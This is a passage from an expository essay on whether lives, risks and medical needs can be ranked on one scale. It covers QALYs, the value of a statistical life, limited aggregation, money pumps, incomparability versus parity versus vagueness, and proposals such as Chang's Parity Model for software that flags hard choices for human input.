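The shorter, healthier lives score 2% higher. If the survey had put the quality of life at 0.72 instead of 0.70, the longer lives would have scored higher, with 20,160. The ranking changes at about 0.714, and few people would claim to know the value of imperfect health that precisely. Herlitz uses the example to argue that a plausible health scale will leave some comparisons open.

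A more serious objection concerns disability. Suppose two patients need the same life-saving operation, and each would live for 20 more years with it. One has a disability that the survey rates at 0.7. Saving that patient produces 14 QALYs and saving the other produces 20, so a program that maximises QALYs saves the patient without the disability, even though the operation works equally well for both. The rating is also questionable, because people with a disability often rate their own lives higher than the general public does.

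Defenders of QALYs can change the scale by counting every year of added life as 1, whatever the patient's health. This removes the bias between the two patients, but a drug that adds 20 years of constant pain then scores the same as one that adds 20 healthy years. Defenders can instead keep the quality numbers and multiply the results by "equity weights", which Herlitz considers compatible with cost-effectiveness analysis. Either change may improve the scale, but defenders have to decide what is fair before they adjust the numbers to match, so they can't use the scale to settle the dispute about fairness.

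### The value of a statistical life

QALYs aren't measured in money, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of a guard rail. For such comparisons, governments use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in a Federal Register notice (2026), defines it in terms of a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Economists estimate it partly from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra $1,420 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $14.2 million for one expected death, and that amount is the VSL.

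The US Department of Transportation currently uses the same figure. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; page last updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to account for inflation and growth in real incomes. Other agencies set their own values.

The method measures what people pay, and richer people can pay more, so applied literally it would value a rich pedestrian's life above a poor one's. US agencies generally avoid this by using one figure for everyone, and their departures from that practice have drawn objections. The Environmental Protection Agency caused an outcry in 2003 by using a lower value for people over 65. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value for people under 18, to $26 million, and in February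 2026 it withdrew the change. The commission objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value of a person's life would halve on their 18th birthday. A uniform figure is probably the right choice, but it rests on a principle of equal treatment rather than on the willingness-to-pay data.

*EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including the deaths avoided. The agency announced the change in its analysis of a rule on power plant turbines, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence". The decision rests on uncertainty in the estimates, not on a principle against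 pricing lives, and it does not abolish the VSL. ABC News (2026) reported that the agency would resume the calculations once it was confident in its modelling, and that its administrator, Lee Zeldin, insisted it would still consider lives saved.

The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Carrier Management (2026) that the change would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation. He described it as valuing expected lives saved at zero. The agency has left the value blank rather than setting it at zero, but if an analysis states a rule's costs in dollars and omits its main benefit, the total looks the same as if that benefit were worth nothing. Officials can still consider the deaths separately, but nobody outside the agency can then check how much weight the deaths were given.

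### Can many small harms outweigh a large one?

Any scale that adds up losses across people lets enough small losses outweigh a death, which many people find unacceptable. If preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million, a safety rule that prevents one death but costs 15 million people a dollar each isn't worth adopting.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes such a case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching. If a common scale gives each viewer's annoyance any fixed value above zero, enough viewers will outweigh Jones.

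One reply is to accept this result. People drive to football matches, and a few die on the way, so a society that permits this already accepts some deaths for the sake of many small pleasures. But each driver runs a small risk for their own benefit, while Jones would suffer for the benefit of others.

In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise known as *limited aggregation*, in which smaller claims add up against a larger one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. He considers a smaller claim relevant if a person with that claim could reasonably put it ahead of a stranger's larger one. Someone may save their own leg instead of a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death, however many there are.

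This gives the right answer about Jones, and it lets the vehicle add up risks, since a 0.08 risk of death is clearly relevant to a 0.20 risk. But it gives up the common scale, because its pairwise verdicts form a cycle that no assignment of numbers can reproduce. Enough lost legs are worse than a death, and enough lost fingers may be worse than all those legs, but if a lost finger is not relevant to a death, no number of lost fingers is worse than the death. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on which others are available. Anyone who wants a complete ordering must either allow enough viewers to outweigh Jones or find another way to rule out adding up their losses.

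### The argument from the word "better"

The scales so far assume that every comparison has an answer. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend this assumption using the logic of comparative words. They hold that if x and y can each be ranked for some quality, then either x has at least as much of it as y, or y has at least as much as x.

Dorr and colleagues argue partly from inferences that seem obviously valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. A sceptic might say people are overgeneralising from easy cases. They reply that many inferences hold in most cases without seeming valid. Most food isn't pecan pie, but nobody thinks "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is a good argument.

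Their other main argument uses the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Take the standard example of a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer, and suppose the two are incomparable and stay so if the clarinettist earns $10 more. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If this can happen once, it should happen all the way down the salary scale. For any two clarinet careers $10 apart, some law career is incomparable with both.
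2. Some clarinet careers are good and others, with very low pay, are not, so somewhere a cut of $10 takes a career from good to not good.
3. Consider the law career that is supposed to be incomparable with the careers on either side of that line. If it is good, it is better than the clarinet career that is not good. If it is not good, the good clarinet career is better than it.
4. Either way it is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the first step.

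The same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so an opponent who says that incomparability stops at the line between good and not good would have to accept many such lines, and nothing about clarinets and salaries explains them. The more natural response is to deny that good things are always better than things that aren't good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to this second argument and maintains that incomparability is possible.

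Even if the argument is sound, it proves less about software than it seems to. Dorr and colleagues think that apparent gaps are borderline cases of vague words. One of the two paths could then be at least as good as the other while nothing settles which. They also exempt technical relations that people define for themselves, so an engineer's rule of "choose B only if it dominates A" can leave gaps without breaking any law of English.

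### The money-pump argument

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to a worse result than they could have had for free. Gustafsson (2022) uses one in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

Experts who accept every weight from 0.6 to 0.9 can be led to a worse choice, because they prefer neither path A nor path B. Suppose they have settled on A for a vehicle's software, and someone offers to replace it with B. They don't object. Someone then offers to replace B with A⁻, which is path A with a slightly higher risk of 0.201. B's weighted risk is between 0.176 and 0.224, depending on the weight, so they don't object to this swap either. They end up with A⁻ when they could have kept A, which is better at every weight.

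Each swap is only permissible, though, and cautious experts would refuse the first one. Gustafsson therefore designs a sequence in which caution itself leads to the loss. Let A⁻⁻ be path A at a risk of 0.202, and B⁻ be path B at a risk of 0.081 for each person. The experts begin with A and know that four offers are coming. Each of the first three ends the sequence if they accept it:

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
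|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | Keep A |

They reason backwards. At offer 4 they might choose either option. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave them with B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not get them anything they prefer to B, so they would accept B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, and they might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave them with A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and could not get them anything they prefer to A⁻. So they accept A⁻, although they could have kept A by refusing every offer.

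The reasoning depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. The experts could avoid the loss by remembering what they had turned down and never accepting anything worse. At offer 4 they would take A, since they had already refused B. Gustafsson considers such past options sunk costs, which shouldn't affect a rational choice. But a rule that prevents a certain loss seems sensible, and software can easily follow it by storing the options it has refused. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* makes the wider point that conclusions like Gustafsson's are not mathematical theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

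The argument is also about what a rational agent must prefer, so it would not show that either path really is better. A program can easily achieve completeness in this sense. Gustafsson gives the analogy of a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but has a procedure for finding any sum when asked. A scoring formula with a fixed weight is such a procedure, whether or not the weight is defensible.

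### What minimising expected deaths assumes

The simplest common scale the vehicle could use is the number of expected deaths. Path A is better on this scale, with 0.20 expected deaths against 0.24. The calculation is quick, treats everyone alike and doesn't involve guessing how good a pedestrian's life is. Harsanyi's theorem gives this scale a respectable basis if everyone's survival has the same weight.

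Other scales are equally easy to compute. Suppose the lone pedestrian is young and has 60 years left to live, while the other three are elderly and have 15 years each.

| What the scale counts | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.20 | 0.24 | A |
| Expected deaths at $14.2 million each | $2.84 million | $3.41 million | A |
| Expected years of life lost | 12 | 3.6 | B |
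| Sum of each person's risk squared | 0.040 | 0.019 | B |

Converting lives to dollars doesn't change the comparison, because a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) multiplies both totals by the same number. It also applies the VSL beyond its proper use, since the figure comes from the payment people will accept for tiny risks of death, and hardly anyone would take a one in five chance of death at the same rate.

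Counting years of life is closer to what Broome thinks matters, and it reverses the result by a wide margin, but the German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing people by age would forbid it. Squaring the risks is a simple way to treat a concentrated risk as worse than the same total risk spread across several people. An engineer who simply adds the risks has decided that concentration doesn't matter, which is equivalent to setting the weight w in the formula to 1, a value outside the experts' range.

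## The view that some comparisons have no determinate answer

The experts who accept every weight from 0.6 to 0.9 can rank most pairs of paths, but not A and B. Anyone who believes in a complete ordering has to conclude that the experts have made a mistake or stopped thinking too early. Many philosophers think instead that the values at stake settle many comparisons and leave others open, so even experts who had thought the matter through might have no answer about A and B.

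### The small improvement argument

The usual argument for this view starts with two options that are very different but similar in overall merit. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines a diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie based only on which tastes better to the diner right now. The diner tries both and finds neither better. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but the diner may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. By the small improvement test, the sorbet and the plain pie were therefore not equally tasty.

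In general form, the argument goes as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B. By steps 2 and 3, A+ is better than A but not better than B. So A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

Every step has to compare the items in the same respect, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". If the comparison is about taste, putting a dollar bill under the plate doesn't count as improving the pie.

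The logic of the fourth step is hard to fault, so critics attack the judgments in steps 1 and 3. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) describes two ways to do this. First, people may be wrong about very different things, and A may be slightly better than B without anyone being able to tell. Second, "better" may be vague. It could be unsettled whether A and B are equally good and whether A+ is better than B, even though A+ is clearly better than A. Those three claims are consistent with each other and with one of the three ordinary relations holding between A and B. The argument therefore makes a good case that A is not *clearly* better than, worse than or equal to B, but it does not explain why.

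### The same argument with numbers

The experts' comparison of A and B remains unsettled after a larger improvement to A, as it did after a tiny one. As before, A has a loss of 0.20 and B has a loss of 0.08 + 0.16w, where w is the weight on total expected deaths, so A is better only when w is above 0.75.

Let A+ be path A with the lone pedestrian's risk cut from 0.20 to 0.19. Only one person is at risk, so the total risk and the highest individual risk are both 0.19, and A+ scores 0.19 at every weight.

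| Weight w | Cost of A | Cost of A+ | Cost of B | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.176 | B, A+, A |
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.192 | A+, B, A |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.224 | A+, A, B |

A+ ranks above A in every row. It ranks below B at 0.6 and above B at 0.7 and 0.9, so the experts still have no answer, even though the improvement from A to A+ would prevent one death in every hundred such emergencies.

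A large enough change in risk settles the comparison. If the lone pedestrian's risk fell below 0.176, path A would be better than B at every weight the experts accept, and if it rose above 0.224, B would be better at every weight. The comparison is indeterminate only between those two figures. Someone who holds this view can therefore give software firm instructions for most emergencies.

The table shows that the experts' position is coherent, but someone who thinks that one weight is correct, though nobody knows which one, could draw up the same table.

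### Ranking by every permissible ordering

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, turn this kind of table into a general account of what "better" means. They call a preference permissible if it would not be a mistake to have it. When several criteria matter and nothing fixes their relative weights, there is usually a range of admissible weights, and each set of weights produces one permissible ordering of the options. One option is better than another only if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equally good only if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. If the orderings disagree, neither option is better and they are not equally good.

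By this definition A+ is better than A, and neither of them is better than B, worse than B or equal to it.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add that comparisons can be open to different degrees. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It is somewhat easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and easy over Salieri. They suggest measuring the degree of openness by the proportion of permissible orderings that favour one side. Einstein is "almost better" than a composer if nearly all of these orderings rank him higher.

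This could be useful to an engineer, who might reasonably feel more comfortable choosing a path that wins at nearly every weight. But the figure depends heavily on what one counts. Leaving aside exact ties, the three options in the table have three permissible orderings, and A ranks above B in one of them. A wins on half of the weight range, from 0.75 to 0.9. The experts could also state their range as a ratio, with a unit of expected deaths counting for between 1.5 and 9 times as much as a unit of individual risk. A wins whenever the ratio is above 3, which is 80% of that range. So the same opinions put A's support at 33%, 50% or 80%. Hájek and Rabinowicz describe counting orderings as an especially simple measure and extend their account to infinitely many orderings, but someone still has to defend a particular way of counting. All three methods give the same answer to whether A wins at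 *every* weight, and that test seems much safer to build into software.

"Almost better" also lacks transitivity, which programmers usually take for granted in comparisons. Each option in a series can be almost better than the one before it while the last is worse than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim in population ethics that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids the conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

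### Incomparable or on a par?

Joseph Raz gave the view its best-known modern form in the 1980s. As Andersson and Herlitz recount in their edited collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Raz treated the pattern in the small improvement argument as "the mark of incommensurability" and considered options that show it incomparable. He thought incomparability arises mainly because how much each criterion contributes to value is incompletely defined. Applied to the vehicle, this means that the value of human lives fixes w only to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and there is no more precise figure to discover.

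Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but she denies that they are incomparable. She thinks that philosophers have borrowed the idea that "more", "less" and "equal" are the only possible relations from quantities such as length and weight. Values have qualities as well as quantities, so the difference between two options can have a size without favouring either one. Such options are on a par. Sorbet and pie differ in taste, unlike two identical bowls of sorbet, but the difference does not favour either dessert.

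Chang's main argument that such options are comparable starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they do not seem equally creative either. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

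The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to this argument by Martijn Boot, Luke Elson and Henrik Andersson. One worry is that the argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. The vehicle example gives another reason for doubt. Suppose the risk on path A starts at 0.23, where B wins at every weight, and falls in steps of 0.001. Between 0.225 and 0.223 the comparison stops being determinate. Raz could say that incomparability begins there, and Chang's principle is little more than a denial of that claim.

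Rabinowicz defines parity without using the chain. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. They are incomparable only if people ought neither to prefer one to the other nor to be indifferent between them. His most promising example of incomparability is a parent forced to choose which of two children to save.

In the vehicle case, someone who thinks that 0.6 and 0.9 are both defensible weights would permit a preference for either path and so class A and B as on a par in Rabinowicz's sense. Someone who thinks it wrong even to form a preference about which pedestrian to endanger would class the paths as incomparable, a position close to the ban on comparing lives.

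### Vagueness

John Broome, who defends a common scale for lives, thinks vagueness alone explains all such cases. Some colours are definitely redder than a given orange, some definitely are not, and others are borderline. "Better" has borderline cases too. Broome uses a standard theory on which a vague word has many possible precise meanings, called *sharpenings*, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on every one. In the running example, each weight from 0.6 to 0.9 is a sharpening of "better". At every weight, one of the paths is at least as good as the other, so it is definitely true that one of them is. It is not definitely true of either path in particular, because which path is better depends on the weight.

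Broome at first relied on the *collapsing principle* to show that vagueness rules out both Raz's and Chang's accounts. Under this principle, if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. The reasoning is that B has the higher standing, which should be enough to make it better.

If A stays fixed while B gradually improves from definitely worse than A to definitely better, there might be a zone in the middle where it is definitely false that either is better. The zone's upper edge would presumably be blurred, so just above the zone it would be false that A was better than B and unsettled whether B was better than A. The collapsing principle rules out that combination, so a zone with blurred edges is impossible. Since "better" is clearly vague, Broome concluded that there is no zone.

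Erik Carlson gave a counterexample to the principle in 2004. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that certainly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is unsettled whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. So it is false that Beth is better than Alf, but unsettled whether Alf is better than Beth. The principle implies that Alf is definitely better, which seems wrong.

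Luke Elson's counterexample concerns a tourist who prefers large countries to ones that are not large, and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France might be better than Ireland, so by the collapsing principle France is definitely better. That can be true only if France is definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome accepts that this shows the principle is not universally true, though he calls the tourist's preference highly contrived and still regards the principle as some evidence for his view.

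Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the same conclusion without the principle. He argues that everyone already needs vagueness to explain words like "bald", which depends on both the number of hairs and their distribution, with no exact exchange rate between the two. The same is true of price and adventure when someone compares an expensive trip to see polar bears with a cheap beach holiday. If the score of a holiday is αP + A, where P is price and A is adventure, and it is vague whether α is 0.5 or 0.6, then it can be vague which holiday is better. Elson therefore questions the need for a new kind of value relation when a vague exchange rate can explain these cases. His explanation fits the weight range very well. It also explains why nobody would want to insist that the range ends at exactly 0.6 rather than 0.59, since the word "defensible" is itself vague.

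Chang raises a serious objection in the same collection. When a word is vague, people can settle a borderline case by an arbitrary decision. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, someone can declare that he is, and nothing remains to discuss. But if a person torn between banking and interior design declares that banking is the better career, the question is as open as before. The importance of careers doesn't fully explain this, because a teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's hasn't settled that question either.

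Elson replies that if two people agree that neither option is better, they have no substantive disagreement left. If one of them still has grounds for preferring one option, it is odd to say that neither is better. The reply seems right about the logic, but Chang's observation still describes the vehicle case fairly well. If an engineer defined "better" as "lower cost at w = 0.8", the word would be precise, but the lone pedestrian could still ask why it should mean that.

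### The view that people just do not know

The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Paul Forrester as a recent defender of the possibility that every such comparison has a hidden answer. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's argument from the word "better" also supports complete comparability.

Chang first replies that ignorance cannot explain the dessert case. The diner has authority over what tastes better to the diner, so there is no hidden fact to discover. She also gives a weightier example, in which a patient chooses between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. She thinks that once we see that some hard choices have nothing to do with ignorance, we can reasonably suppose the same of others.

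This probably does not extend to the vehicle, because no engineer has personal authority over how to divide a risk of death among strangers. Chang also replies that people need only *practical certainty*, meaning enough confidence for the purpose at hand. Someone who is fairly sure the kitchen lights are off need not go home to check. But, as she says, the standard rises with the stakes, and a parent who may have left a baby in a hot car needs to be far surer. Practical certainty that neither path is better is therefore harder to reach when the choice concerns who might be killed. This makes the ignorance view more of a threat here than in choices between desserts or careers, even though its supporters have not said how anyone could find out that the correct weight was, for example, 0.71.

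### Partial comparisons between people

The weight w sets the trade-off between two considerations. Comparisons between people raise the same problem, and Amartya Sen proposed treating them in a similar way in 1970. Sen answered Robbins's doubts about such comparisons by pointing out that some are obvious. For example, hardly anyone doubts that the other Romans together lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained.

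Sen's solution, *partial comparability*, allowed a range of weights for each person's welfare instead of one exact weight or none. One outcome is better than another if its weighted total is higher for every combination of weights in the range. This gives a partial ranking of outcomes.

The size of the range determines how much the ranking covers. As before, let *a* be the lone pedestrian's weight, and let each of the others have a weight of 1. The expected loss is then 0.20*a* on path A and 0.24 on path B.

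- If *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the loss on A is between 0.18 and 0.22, so A is better.
- If *a* lies between 0.5 and 2, the loss on A is between 0.10 and 0.40, and the comparison is open.
- If path B endangered 30 people instead of three, its loss would be 2.4, and A would be better even with the wider range.

With one exact set of weights, Sen's method gives a complete ordering. If every positive weight is allowed, it ranks one outcome above another only when somebody gains and nobody loses. Sen showed that there are many defensible positions between these extremes, and that someone can reject exact comparisons without rejecting all comparisons.

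Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes two possible reasons why the exact weights are missing. A comparison is *underdetermined* if the evidence fits more than one answer. It is *indeterminate* if, in addition, no further fact makes one of those answers correct. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could discover this if the ratio were the same for every pleasure and pain. List finds that this problem remains even if researchers know how each person ranks every option and gamble and can measure facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity, because they would still have to assume how feelings relate to those measurements.

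List likens the problem of comparing welfare between people to a translation problem described by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and on Quine's account no observation of the speaker's behaviour could decide between them. People still translate successfully because they follow long-standing conventions about which translation to use. List argues that people can compare welfare in a similar way, without being arbitrary, if they give certain states of affairs the same moral significance for everyone or adopt a fixed link between observable signs and welfare. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, is more optimistic and treats the difficulty as one of limited knowledge.

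List's first method is the natural one for the vehicle. If everyone agrees to count each pedestrian's death as an equal loss, then *a* is 1 and path A has the lower expected loss. Counting deaths equally is a moral decision, though hardly an arbitrary one. But it does not settle *w*, because people who count every death equally can still disagree about how much it matters that one person bears a concentrated risk.

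### Why medical need has no exact measure

Many health systems aim to treat the patients in greatest need first. In *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, Herlitz (2016) argues that any reasonable version of that aim will leave some pairs of patients unranked.

Herlitz begins by arguing that a reasonable measure of need has to combine how ill patients are with how much they could benefit from treatment. If only illness counted, a patient whom no treatment could help might come first. If only the capacity to benefit counted, a very ill patient and a nearly healthy one would have equal need whenever treatment would do them the same amount of good. Herlitz measures both illness and benefit in years of healthy life. Illness is measured as a shortfall, the gap between a patient's prospects and a life in perfect health to the age of 120, a benchmark he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The benefit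 is the number of QALYs that treatment would add.

Anna has a spinal injury that will paralyse her from the waist down unless she gets treatment, which would cure her completely. Ben has severe schizophrenia, and treatment would help him only slightly. Charles has the same injury as Anna, and also a bruised shoulder.

| Patient | Health shortfall | Capacity to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 20 |
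| Ben | 50 | 5 |
| Charles | 20.00001 | 20 |

Suppose that the best formula makes Anna's and Ben's needs exactly equal. If the formula is a weighted sum, the shortfall must count half as much as the benefit, which gives each a score of 30. Charles needs treatment slightly more than Anna, so he would also need it more than Ben. Whether a man with severe schizophrenia comes first would then depend on a bruise. Herlitz finds this unbelievable and concludes that Anna's and Ben's needs are not equal. He doesn't choose between parity and vagueness as the explanation.

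Defenders of an exact formula could reply that any relevant difference, however small, should break a real tie. They could add that the result looks absurd only because no doctor could know that two such different patients were exactly tied. This reply is consistent, but it requires the formula to draw distinctions far finer than anyone can justify. If the defensible weights on shortfall ran from 0.4 to 0.6, Anna would score between 28 and 32 and Ben between 25 and 35. Anna would rank first at the lowest weight and Ben at the highest. Adding a bruise to Anna's injuries would change neither ranking, as in the comparison of A+ with B.

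Herlitz thinks need can still serve as a guide. A patient with both a larger shortfall and a larger capacity to benefit has the greater need however the two are weighted, and in many other pairs the patients' needs will differ enough that the exact weights do not matter.

### Closing the gap, and picking an option

More thought may be worthwhile whichever explanation is correct. Experts who begin with a range of 0.6 to 0.9 might conclude after more discussion that no weight above 0.74 is defensible, and path B would then be the better choice. They could also narrow the range to 0.7 to 0.8 and still have no answer. The explanations differ over what remains once people have narrowed the range as far as they can.

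| Explanation | Could more thought or data close the remaining gap? | May someone pick either path? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | In principle, by finding the correct weight | Only as a guess, which may be wrong |
| Incomparability (Raz) | No | Yes, since reason rules out neither |
| Vagueness (Broome, Elson) | No, but people can make the rule more precise | Neither definitely yes nor definitely no |
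| Parity (Chang) | No | Not as if it were a tie; the chooser can commit to one |

Raz holds that when options are incomparable, wanting one can make it rational to choose it, as when someone wants a pear more than a banana. Chang objects that if the want was relevant, it should already have counted in the comparison, and if it was irrelevant, bringing it in changes the question. Raz's answer is even less attractive for the vehicle, because an engineer's wanting path A is no reason to put a stranger at risk. Herlitz similarly worries that if hospital decision-makers may choose freely in every open case, their prejudices can produce a pattern in which patients with certain conditions regularly lose, although no single decision breaks the rule.

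Chang reserves arbitrary picking, such as by coin toss, for options that are equally good. When options are on a par, she thinks people can create a new reason to choose one by committing themselves to it, as someone might commit to a career. It is less clear how a company could do this on behalf of pedestrians who have not agreed to it.

The difference between incomparability and vagueness is clearest when people choose more than once. In the simplest money pump, the experts swap path A for B and then B for A⁻, which has a risk of 0.201, and end up with a worse path than they started with. If A and B are incomparable, and B and A⁻ are too, each swap is permissible. If the comparison is vague, the experts have definitely made a mistake. The first swap is a mistake at every weight above 0.75, and the second is a mistake at every weight below about 0.756, so no weight in the range makes both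 acceptable. Broome regards this as an important advantage of his account, even though the account doesn't identify which swap was the mistake.

Elson has argued that once the experts have chosen B over A, they ought not to then choose A⁻ over B. Broome thinks they may come to regret the first choice and reasonably reverse it, even at a small loss. A program that kept w fixed at any one value in the range would never make both choices.

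## Whether software can recognise an indeterminate comparison

A program with a fixed weight is always consistent, but it cannot represent the experts' view of paths A and B. Its only possible outputs are that A is better, that B is better, or that they tie, and the experts think none of these is established.

### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that no AI system could recognise when two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to a single number. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So if Ruth Chang is right that some options are on a par, no such function can represent them.

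Goodman uses the same point against a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people value and learns it from their choices. When two options are on a par, a person may have no preference until the moment of choosing, so choosing the apple pie does not show that it is at least as good as the sorbet.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. One survey found more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions cannot in general all hold at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But the proof shows only that designers face a trade-off. One definition could still be better overall, just as one path can be clearly better than another without being better in every respect.

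The argument about numbers limits only programs that give each option a single number. A program could store two costs for each path, one at each end of the experts' weight range, and rank one path above another only when both of its costs are lower. It would then rank A+, the version of path A with a risk of 0.19, above A and leave both unranked against B. This takes a few lines of ordinary code. Developers can also train a program to sort pairs into four categories, even with a single measure of error.

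Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), raise a more practical difficulty. Parity is not transitive. Michelangelo and a slightly improved Michelangelo may both be on a par with Mozart, although the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. They infer that a learning system would need new kinds of data about pairs, since scores for individual items would not be enough. For 100 items, there are up to 4,950 pairs. Storing two costs per path avoids this problem, because a program can reproduce the pattern from those numbers. The problem is more serious when nobody can state the relevant weights and the program has to learn from people's verdicts.

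### Chang's Parity Model

Chang agrees with Goodman about existing software but wants to redesign it. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines recognise hard choices and seek human input on them. She describes this design, called the Parity Model, in the 2025 workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*.

One change Chang proposes is to give the machine judgments about value, such as that a patient is gravely ill. Software usually works instead with measurable proxies for what people care about, and she thinks no proxy is reliable across a wide range of circumstances. An American health program, for example, used predicted medical costs to find the sickest patients. It missed more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified, because Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker. But Chang allows developers to derive the value judgments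 from ordinary data, so a bad proxy could still distort them. A vehicle would face the same problem, since it would have to infer unfairness from the positions and speeds its sensors detect.

She also wants separate, smaller algorithms for different kinds of choice, each covering situations in which the same values matter. Hiring factory managers and hiring philosophy professors, for example, would use different programs.

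The third change would let the machine return "hard choice", as well as choosing one option, choosing the other or tossing a coin. Suppose it returns "hard choice" for two job candidates, one more productive and the other more creative. The hiring committee might commit itself to productivity, and the machine would then make the smallest change to its weights that puts the more productive candidate first. It would apply the new weights to later applicants. The committee could also choose a candidate without committing to anything, which Chang calls drifting. The machine would record that choice but still treat the pair as hard.

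In the vehicle case, a company might commit to giving total deaths more importance. To make A the better path, it would have to raise the bottom of the weight range from 0.6 to just above 0.75. A+ would then beat B too. If the lone pedestrian's risk were 0.21, however, the tipping point would be about 0.81, so the comparison would still be indeterminate.

Chang holds that the relation between the options never permits a coin toss when they are on a par, but always permits one when the problem is uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. Software could not apply this rule unaided, because the two costs for each path show that the comparison is open but not whether the cause is parity or vagueness.

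She accepts that waiting for people may make her model too slow for some uses, and suggests that areas full of hard choices are less suitable for AI anyway. Her suggestion, applied to driving, is close to Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's case for limiting automation.

The project is at an early stage. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models, focuses partly on recruitment and includes a prototype app for personal decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute lists it among its grants, under Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes. Goodman is leading a separate project, also at an early stage, on algorithms to help senior military commanders recognise hard choices. In February 2026 Chang told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*) that the redesign would be expensive but that alignment was impossible without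 it. She still thought machines could not make the commitments themselves.

### Why standard methods miss open comparisons

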